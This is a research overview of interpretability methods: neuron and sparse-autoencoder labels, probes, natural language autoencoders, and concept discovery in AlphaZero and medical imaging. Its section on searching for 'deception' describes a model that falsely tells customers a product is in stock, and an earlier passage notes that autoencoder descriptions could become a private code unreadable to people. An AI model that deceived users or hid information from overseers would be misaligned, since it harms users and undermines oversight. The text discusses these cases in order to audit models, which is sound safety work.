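The lens also can't identify structure that has no word, because it scores activations against the model's own vocabulary. For the lease cluster it might return "unless" and "except", which would help if the texts share exceptions but mislead if they share only their length. The 10% figure must also depend on some limit, such as how many words may be combined at once. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so without a limit, a mixture of word directions could probably reconstruct almost any activation.

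The lens can also describe what individual neurons add to an activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The inputs alone look like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automated description of them doesn't mention John. But the lens expresses an output vector in words, so the count of concepts could miss any part of the vector that corresponds to no word.

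### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) lets researchers check a description against the activation it describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction as similar to the original as possible. According to Anthropic's summary, the descriptions were uninformative at first and improved along with the reconstructions.

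Reconstruction is a stronger check than fluency. A verbalizer would write plausible text even for (5, −7, 3), a point that no input reaches, just as GPT-J wrote definitions for random points. But if the text contained nothing specific to that point, the reconstructor couldn't recover the point from it.

Describing an activation in words almost unavoidably loses some information. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 1,660 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536. Most of those bits may not matter. If Mabrok's estimate of about 20 dimensions held for such a layer, 20 coordinates at 10 bits each would take 200 bits, which could easily fit in a paragraph. But natural English carries much less information per token than the theoretical maximum, and it is poor at giving exact strengths. A text can convey that an activation is about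 a cat more easily than that its value along the cat direction is 0.86.

The score also doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. During training, the two models could develop a private code in which "dog" stands for an exception to a rule just stated. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the description, read as ordinary English, would be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. It treats the mention of dogs as unlikely to be a true account of what the model is computing, but doesn't call it false, because the activation might still represent dogs for some reason.

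A private code could also express unnamed structure without making it any clearer to people. One test would be to have another model paraphrase the description before it reaches the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stayed good, the information would lie in what the words mean, but if it got much worse, the original wording had probably served as a code. People could also test whether the description is usable by trying to pick out new texts with it.

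### Why the percentages don't add up

The neuron audits count neurons or poles, the studies of SAEs and the J-space measure variance, and Tigges and colleagues' simulations measure loss. These measures can give opposite impressions of the same layer. Suppose a layer has 100 independent neurons, of which 97 are labelled and have a variance of 1 each, and three are unlabelled and have a variance of 50 each. The unlabelled neurons make up 3% of the neurons but 61% of the variance. If the rest of the network doesn't use them, they have no effect on the loss.

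The percentages are better evidence about the labels than about the neurons. In 2023, researchers could adequately describe almost none of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Three years later, Cammarata found one main meaning for most of the neurons he sampled from the same model. Even if a stricter judge halved his figure, many neurons that had seemed indescribable needed only better tools or a less literal description. A poor automated label is therefore weaker evidence of unnamed structure than it seemed in 2023.

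For a similar reason, a good label is weak evidence against unnamed structure. If a neuron tracks something that no language has a word for, but which overlaps heavily with sarcasm, a judge given the label "sarcasm" may still do well at detection. The audit would then count the neuron as understood. The unnamed part would show up only as activity the label fails to predict. In Tigges and colleagues' simulations, the missing part was 27% of the recoverable effect.

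## Where human words mislead as a map of a model

English has the word "sarcasm" because people often need to talk about it. A neuron that tracks something similar formed during training because it helped to predict text. The word and the neuron needn't have the same boundaries, even if they overlap a lot. Vocabularies also leave out plenty of real structure, including differences that people can easily see, and colour is the best-measured case.

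### What colour names leave out

The World Color Survey collected names for 330 colour chips from native speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies. If every chip came up equally often, identifying one exactly would take log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits. English has eleven basic colour terms, which can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Each term would have to cover 30 chips on average.

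Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, tested whether languages give up this detail efficiently. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred idea M of a colour Y and picks a word W for it. The best vocabulary minimises

I(M;W) − β·I(Y;W)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's exact idea. The second contains its accuracy, the number of bits the word gives a listener about the colour, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. Suppose splitting "green" into two words adds 0.3 bits of complexity and 0.2 bits of accuracy. The split is worthwhile only if β is above 1.5. A word can't give the listener more bits than it carries, so when β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary uses one word for everything. As β grows without limit, every chip gets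 its own word.

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β that fitted it best and measured how far the language fell short of the optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by counting common colour terms. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the analysis and found that languages lie close to the limit, mostly towards the simpler end. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania, who use very few colour names, left many colour tiles unnamed and agreed little about most of the others.

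The 2018 result is partly circular, because the researchers estimated how often people need to mention each colour from the naming data itself. They reduced this problem by testing each language against estimates from other languages. The result still supports the simple explanation that a language can lack a word for a visible, stable distinction because the word would add more complexity than most speakers would find worthwhile.

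That pressure may be much weaker inside a neural network. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that played a colour-discrimination game and developed vocabularies with a trade-off much like that of human languages. This efficiency depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols. The layers of a language model pass each other continuous numbers instead, so the model can keep fine distinctions that a vocabulary would drop.

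### What a model inherits from text

But language models learn from text that people wrote, so human words should fit them better than they fit models trained only on images, game positions or genomes. Lupyan and colleagues cite research in which training image networks with language as well made their representations much closer to people's visual representations.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a mathematical version of the optimistic view. They assume that text comes from a set of hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on, such as tense, topic and sentiment. If the text x almost settles the value of each concept, and some other conditions hold, then the representation a model uses to predict the next token is approximately

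f(x) ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

where A is a matrix that mixes the concepts' log-probabilities and b is a constant. Recovering the concepts is then a matter of undoing the mixture.

Liu and colleagues define the hidden concepts as human-interpretable, so their theorem can't show that text comes from such concepts. The theorem's conditions don't require interpretability. If a factor that nobody has named also shaped the text, the theorem would imply that the representation encodes it in the same way as tense or topic.

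Language models group things partly as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and checked whether more than 40 language models grouped them the same way. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' input embeddings averaged about 0.45, and their best layers reached about 0.55. The researchers told the clustering method how many categories to find, which will have raised the scores.

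The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a bat, for instance, but for most models the correlation between the input embeddings and such ratings was below 0.2. A model can therefore represent something close to the category "bird" without matching people's judgments of what a typical bird is.

Colour shows a similar pattern in models that process both images and text. According to *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), these models mostly agree with people about typical colours but differ on less typical ones. They also give the same colour different names on different objects. Human words therefore seem to fit best at the centre of a category, where people's examples usually come from.

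### Labels that fit only some of the data

Researchers usually label a neuron or latent from the excerpts where it is most active, and the label may not hold for other text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The questions from the website Quora that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had used only one of these collections would have been confident in a wrong label.

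Across four collections of text, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions.

This happens because each collection occupies its own part of the latent space, and sentences that lie close together there tend to resemble each other. The top sentences from each collection therefore come from a different neighbourhood and share its theme. A label based on those sentences describes only that neighbourhood.

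Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project. When a text fitted the explanation, the neuron was active 64% of the time. Only half of the strings that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

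OpenAI's score missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, the five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that the five random excerpts include one is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' values and found no evidence that the model used the neurons to represent the concepts in their explanations.

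Labels for SAE latents have improved on this but have similar gaps. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten new ones like them. They then checked whether the new excerpts activated the latent. The test doesn't use a label, so a bad description can't cause a failure.

Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new excerpts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new excerpts doesn't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the failed excerpts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the excerpts that did activate the latent. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a mathematics latent stays inactive on texts about algebra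 because a separate algebra latent activates instead. Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity on average.

A label can also fit too many latents. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The experts labelled 101 latents "plural nouns", although their notes recorded differences between them, such as responding more strongly to algebra or scientific text. On average, someone given a label would still have to choose between about seven latents. Many of the labels in this collection concern grammatical number, so the repetition may be unusually high. The usual tests can't detect the problem, because a judge who knows only the label "plural nouns" can score well on all 101 latents.

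McCann proposes a stricter test, in which the judge uses a latent's label to tell apart two texts, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only a similar latent. A label that is true of both latents would score about 50%. The difference between the latents may be easy to describe on inspection, or it may have no name, but researchers who see the same label on both have no reason to look for it.

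In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to find out why a label has failed. Several models describe each latent, several metrics score the descriptions, and a researcher uses the points of agreement to sort the latents. A description may have missed a pattern in spelling or word form, or in topic or tone. The fault may instead lie in the SAE, which may have split one concept arbitrarily between two latents or learned a latent whose examples have no coherent pattern.

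This last category is a problem for anyone looking for unnamed structure. If the lease, recipe and chess texts shared something that no describer had a word for, their latent would probably be put in it. Agreement between describers is also weak evidence, because they all learned their vocabulary from human text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that describers may share biases, which is why they also compare metrics.

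### Familiar words for unfamiliar concepts

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment, so they recommend calling the concept it tracks something like "sentiment-M", where M stands for "machine".

A difference between a neuron's label and what it tracks can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a neuron tracks how polite the wording is. In a collection of film reviews, 80% are either positive and polite or negative and rude, and the neuron matches sentiment on all of them. On the other 20%, it matches sentiment half the time. Its total accuracy is 90%, so most people would call it a sentiment neuron. On letters of complaint, which are often polite and nearly always negative, it would be wrong most of the time.

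Hewitt and colleagues think researchers are prone to this mistake because they want to find human-like concepts in networks. Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how readily people see patterns. It included 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, and the annotators weren't told which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of these sets, and only one did in another 38%. A researcher working alone and hoping to find something would presumably do no better.

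A new name can't correct the mistake, but it removes some of the reasons for it. Someone who reads "sentiment" will assume that the neuron handles sarcasm, irony and faint praise as a person would, but has to check if the label is "sentiment-M". Familiar words can also hide real structure. One neuron, described as "cats and cars", looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata noticed the V shapes.

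### Probes that do their own learning

A probe can score well because of its training instead of because of the model. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples, however meaningless, unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. Testing on new texts removes most of this problem but not all, because the same words recur. A probe for nouns can do well by memorising which words are usually nouns, even if the model never groups nouns together.

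John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task works like this:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random category. For example, "cat" might be in category 3 and "lease" in category 1, wherever they appear.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these categories from the activations.
3. Subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

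The model can't have learned the random categories, because the researcher made them up afterwards. The probe can succeed on them only by recognising individual words and memorising their categories. If a large probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, while a small one gets 94% and 60%, the large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech. But its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, compared with 34 for the small probe, so the small probe's result is much better evidence about the model.

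Huang and colleagues' results show why such a comparison matters. They trained probes to detect the concept in an explanation from the values of several neurons at once. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect result.

| Neurons given to the probe | Chosen because their explanations matched | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
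| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, a probe did nearly as well using random ones as using those with suitable labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that the matching neurons had by then supplied most of the relevant information. The random neurons scored well either because the layer spreads information about each concept over many neurons, or because the probe can build a detector for a familiar word from almost any inputs. A control task could help distinguish these explanations.

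If the probe mostly learned the category itself instead of reading it from the model, a researcher would add "noun" or "year" to the map of the latent space where the model has no such unit. The structure the model does have there would stay unnamed, and nobody would know to look for it.

### Unnamed information inside named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network with two parts. The first part scores each input on every concept in a list of named concepts, and the second part makes the final prediction from those scores alone. In practice, unnamed information can still reach the second part through the exact values of the scores, even though every score has a label.

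Suppose such a model has two concepts, "legal" and "food", and must predict whether readers will ask a follow-up question. Readers ask one whenever a text makes an exception to a rule, but "exception" is not one of the model's concepts.

| Text | "Legal" score | "Food" score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease clause with an exception | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Lease clause without one | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
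| Recipe step with an exception | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Recipe step without one | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Counting a score above 0.5 as "yes" gives the right answer for both concepts every time. But the scores also carry a third concept that isn't on the list, which is whether the text makes an exception. Their sum is 1.10 when it does and 0.90 when it doesn't, so the second part can predict the follow-up questions perfectly by checking whether the sum is above 1.

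Training can favour this arrangement. The usual penalty for a concept score is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. If every score were 0.95 or 0.05, whichever is right, the penalties for the two concepts would add up to 2 × 0.051, or about 0.10, per text. With the leak they add up to 0.051 + 0.163, or about 0.21. But without the leak the final prediction is a coin toss, with a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the leak can reduce that penalty almost to zero. If training gives all the penalties equal weight, the leak adds 0.11 to the total and can remove nearly 0.69.

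Rounding each score to 0 or 1 closes this leak, because the sum is then always 1 and the model can only guess. A network with hundreds of concepts could still encode extra information in which concepts it gets wrong. A sharp fall in accuracy after rounding shows that the model was using information beyond the named concepts.

### How complete a set of names is

Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of how much of a model's accuracy a set of concepts can account for, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In simplified notation,

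completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the model's normal accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. To get A_concepts, a researcher replaces each activation with its scores on the concepts, trains a function to rebuild the activation from those scores, and runs the rest of the model on the result. If a model with ten classes normally gets 90% right, and 70% with the rebuilt activations, the completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. The other quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy depends on something outside the set of concepts.

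The measure is useful because it is based on what the model can do, not on how convincing the labels look. If the rebuilding function is good enough, a low score means something is missing. A high score is harder to interpret. In the leakage example, guessing is 50% accurate and the model is 100% accurate, so "legal" and "food" have a completeness of 1 with their exact scores and 0 with rounded ones.

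The formula also doesn't depend on the names. Any 4,096 independent directions, even random ones, can rebuild an activation of 4,096 numbers exactly, so they have a completeness of 1 even if nobody can say what any of them represents. The score is therefore meaningful only for a fairly short list of concepts that people have checked separately. Even then, it covers only the task the researcher measured. Leaving out a concept that matters in one text in 1,000 would lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

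### Searching for "deception"

All these errors matter when somebody audits a model for dangerous behaviour. Suppose an auditor searches the descriptions of a model's latents for "deception" and finds one that is active on spy novels, reports of fraud and philosophical discussions of lying. The label fits these texts about deception, but the latent may stay inactive when the model itself deceives. For example, a model that falsely tells a customer that a product is in stock may represent the situation as closing a sale or keeping the customer happy, or in some way that has no name.

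Other latents may also deserve the same label. McCann recommends reading "the model uses a deception latent" as "the model uses one of the latents labelled deception", which leaves open what the others do. Tian and colleagues make the related point that if a latent for harmful requests responds to only some of them, studying it shows only how the model handles those.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by starting from the behaviour. The auditor would collect conversations in which the model gave a false answer although it had the correct information, pair them with honest answers to similar questions, and look for a difference in the activations. If removing that difference makes the model honest in new conversations, the difference has a causal role, whether or not anyone can describe it. The auditor could then remove only the latent labelled "deception" and see how much of the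 behaviour remains. However, this approach can find only the kinds of false answer that the auditor collected.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. Even the 2023 explanations that Huang and colleagues criticised had an average F1 score of 0.56 without a probe, while randomly matched explanations scored 0. About 94% of the well-described latents in Tian and colleagues' sample responded to more than half of the new excerpts. The label on the Golden Gate Bridge latent correctly predicted the effect when Anthropic turned it up, even though the latent also responds weakly to other monuments. Doctors also rely on rough labels, and can treat a syndrome successfully before anyone knows its cause.

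A "deception" label can be useful to an auditor and still miss many cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misleads the user in 200 of 10,000 conversations, and the "deception" latent is active in 120 of those and in 98 of the honest ones. When the latent is active, the chance that the model is misleading the user rises from 2% to 55%, which is enough to justify an alarm. When it is inactive, the chance falls only to about 0.8%, and 80 misleading conversations go undetected. If switching the latent off stopped the model from misleading users in the 120 conversations where it was active, the label would have helped the developer predict and control the behaviour, but the other 80 conversations would be unchanged.

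## Unnamed structure that people have learned from models

Even when nobody can label a pattern in a model, people can sometimes learn it from examples and check it against something outside the model. In chess they can see whether a plan works, in medicine they can compare a prediction with the patient's records, and in biology they can run an experiment. In the most detailed case, four current or former world chess champions studied unnamed patterns and then did better on new examples.

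### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and these outputs guide a search through sequences of moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although nobody had built them in.

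Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people don't have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task. They assumed that a vector in the latent space could represent a concept.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A gap of that size means that the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. For each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rated as worse. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the better line, so they solved this problem:

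minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the better line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising that sum sets most entries to zero. If the plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

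Suppose a layer holds three numbers and the minimum gap is 1. The better line differs from the worse one by (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) at one step and (−0.1, 0.4, 0.3) at the next. The solution is v = (0, 2.5, 0), which gives gaps of 1.25 and 1, so the concept depends only on the second number.

Schut and colleagues searched two layers that each hold 16,384 numbers. With that many numbers, some vector will fit almost any set of a few dozen comparisons, as with a linear probe. Many of the vectors they extracted represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so extracting a vector was weak evidence of unnamed structure by itself.

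They chose those layers because AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions there than grandmasters' games did, 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. The board positions themselves spanned almost the same number of dimensions in both sets of games, so the difference arose inside the network. But a difference of 3% to 5% is only a hint that AlphaZero has extra concepts.

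### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To find out which vectors were useful, Schut and colleagues tried to teach them to a weaker network:

1. They found new positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the condition for a given vector. These were the concept's examples.
2. As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than a fifth of the examples.
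3. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples.
4. They tested it on the rest.

A second student, which studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, improved much less, so the first student's gain didn't come merely from copying a stronger player. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the first student did as well on a concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training.

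This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues took the k main directions of the activations from human games and the k main directions from AlphaZero's games, and rebuilt each concept vector from each set:

novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

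The novelty score may be biased, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games and might fit the directions from those games slightly better even if they represented familiar ideas. Putting vectors extracted from human games through the same filter would show how large this bias is. An idea can also be missing from grandmasters' games because the players know it and think it is bad.

### Testing the grandmasters

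Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

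| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they scored 13 of 52 (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) after. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

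Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be 2.7 standard errors instead of seven, which is still some evidence of learning but much weaker than the published figure suggests.

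The paper describes no control group of players who studied random positions, although it compared the student network with another student that did. The players may therefore have learned a general habit of looking for strange, slow plans in AlphaZero's puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain, but think it is less likely in players who routinely look for unobvious moves. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and each stage had only four, so one hard puzzle could change a concept's result.

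A larger study could separate the two explanations with little extra work. Each grandmaster already had a different set of concepts, so player 1 could also take the final test on player 2's concepts. If player 1 improved equally on both sets, they would have picked up AlphaZero's general style. A larger gain on the concepts they had studied would mean that they had learned something more specific.

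### Whether the chess concepts have names

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. According to AlphaZero's analysis, White is better with Black's pawn on its new square and would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

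Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. The player's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

Schut and colleagues did not name the concept. They describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, and admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two examples share. They also link it to concepts chess players already have, including "space" and "recapture". All the parts are therefore familiar, but the description is so broad that it would fit many positions outside the concept. Giving the description to another strong player, without the examples, would show whether it is usable.

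The improved scores also don't show that the players learned the concept the vector represents. The players chose moves but never had to sort positions by whether the concept applied. A player could have improved by using a simpler rule, such as looking for a quiet move that makes a later sacrifice work.

The study gives good evidence for the first two of the four grades of reality. The concepts recur in positions that were not used to find them, and they help to predict AlphaZero's moves. Evidence that AlphaZero uses them is more limited. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested causal use by amplifying concepts, but only ones that people already had.

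Whether the concepts are true of chess depends on whether the moves are good. They probably are, because AlphaZero is a strong player, but the answers to the puzzles also came from AlphaZero. Having another strong engine analyse the positions, or play them out from both sides, would be a more independent check.

The more familiar example is move 37, which AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised him and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues use it as an example of knowledge unique to machines. It is weaker evidence of unnamed structure than their own study, because it is one move in one position, and nobody extracted a pattern from the network, collected further examples and tested whether people could learn it. Go players also had a name for that kind of move, a shoulder hit, and were surprised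 mainly by where AlphaGo played it.

### Sex in retinal photographs

In medicine, models usually predict a named property from an unnamed cue. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that if a man and a woman are picked at random, the network has a 97% chance of giving the man the higher "male" score, compared with 50% for guessing. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference that would make this possible.

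Two years later, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had replicated the result. Other groups soon did, though the effect they found was weaker. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, but the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 on a more varied group of patients.

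Researchers know roughly where in retinal photographs the information about sex is. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a 2024 review, identifies the fovea, the pit at the centre of the retina, for Korot and colleagues' model, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, for Munk and colleagues'. But knowing the location doesn't tell us what differs between the sexes, which could be almost anything about the fovea. Dieck and colleagues were responding to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues on factors that people can use to tell sex from these photographs, so people may be able to describe part of the pattern. In 2026, however, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

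There may be no single feature to name, because many weak cues can add up to a strong one, as they do in non-robust features. Suppose the average man differed from the average woman by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 80 independent measurements, such as the angle of a blood vessel or the width of the optic disc. One measurement would distinguish men from women with an AUC of about 0.58, and all 80 together would reach 0.97. A list of these familiar measurements would fully describe the combined cue, even though it has no name of its own.

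These results meet the first two grades, because the pattern recurs in new patients and predicts something the researchers could check in their records. The pattern also seems to be true of the world in at least a limited sense, as a difference between photographs of men's and women's eyes. But without knowing what the difference is, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the eyes and how much from the way people took or selected the photographs.

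### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a similar gap between what a network could predict and what people could see. Networks predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays from hospitals not in their training data, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. They could also predict it from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists widely assumed that this was close to impossible. The study treats race as a social category, not a biological one, so it checked the predictions against how patients described themselves.

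Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | AUC of 0.55 by itself |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52 to 0.61 by themselves |
| Breast density and age | 0.61, against 0.81 for the mammograms |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | At most 0.65, against more than 0.95 for the X-rays |
| Bone density | 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients after removing it from the images |
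| One part of the image | A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole |

Accuracy stayed high after the coarse structure of the X-rays was filtered out, even when people could no longer make out any anatomy. It also held up when much of the fine texture was removed instead. The cue is therefore spread across the image and across levels of detail, which makes it hard to point to or remove.

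A network can also learn about a hospital or a scanner when researchers think it is learning about patients. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, describes work by Zech and colleagues in which models predicted pneumonia partly by recognising where an X-ray came from. Gichoya and colleagues made this explanation less likely for their own results by testing on other hospitals' images and by training models on images from a single hospital or type of equipment. Those models still worked. They couldn't rule out that the models combined weak cues, and one earlier study of 1,296 X-rays had found an AUC of only 0.66.

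The X-ray cue recurs across several image collections and is predictive in them, but Gichoya and colleagues didn't isolate it inside a network or find a description for it. It could be a property of bodies, of how staff take and process the images, or of both. The cue is therefore good evidence that images contain information experts don't notice, but weaker evidence for any particular unnamed concept.

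### Proteins and genomes

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict the missing amino acids in a chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of one such model, ESM-2, with about 10,000 latents per layer. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database where experts record what the parts of each protein do.

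In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. When the model's weights were randomly shuffled, no latents matched a concept, although hundreds still tracked single amino acids. So the matches depend on training on proteins, but some latents that look interpretable do not.

The criterion for a match was an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. This is fairly loose, because a latent that covers every instance of a concept passes if slightly more than a third of its activity falls within that concept. Simon and Zou also counted a region as found if the latent was active on any part of it. For example, one latent marks two positions in a type of enzyme region that is hundreds of amino acids long, so it was counted as finding all 45 regions even though it covers only 1.1% of their positions. Counting by region is sensible for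 a latent that tracks a small part of a larger unit, but it means that a concept can match a latent without fully describing it.

Even so, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of the latents across the layers. Biologists may already have names for what the rest track. One group of latents without a Swiss-Prot label responds to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes that attach sugars. The catalogues are also small. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of animals, plants and fungi held only about 350 of them in 2025.

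Simon and Zou also used latents to suggest entries missing from the database. If a latent for a known binding site is active on a protein with no such site on record, the record may be incomplete. A laboratory test could confirm that the site exists, but the latent would still represent a concept that already had a name. Simon and Zou describe some other latents as potentially new motifs, which would be better candidates for unnamed structure.

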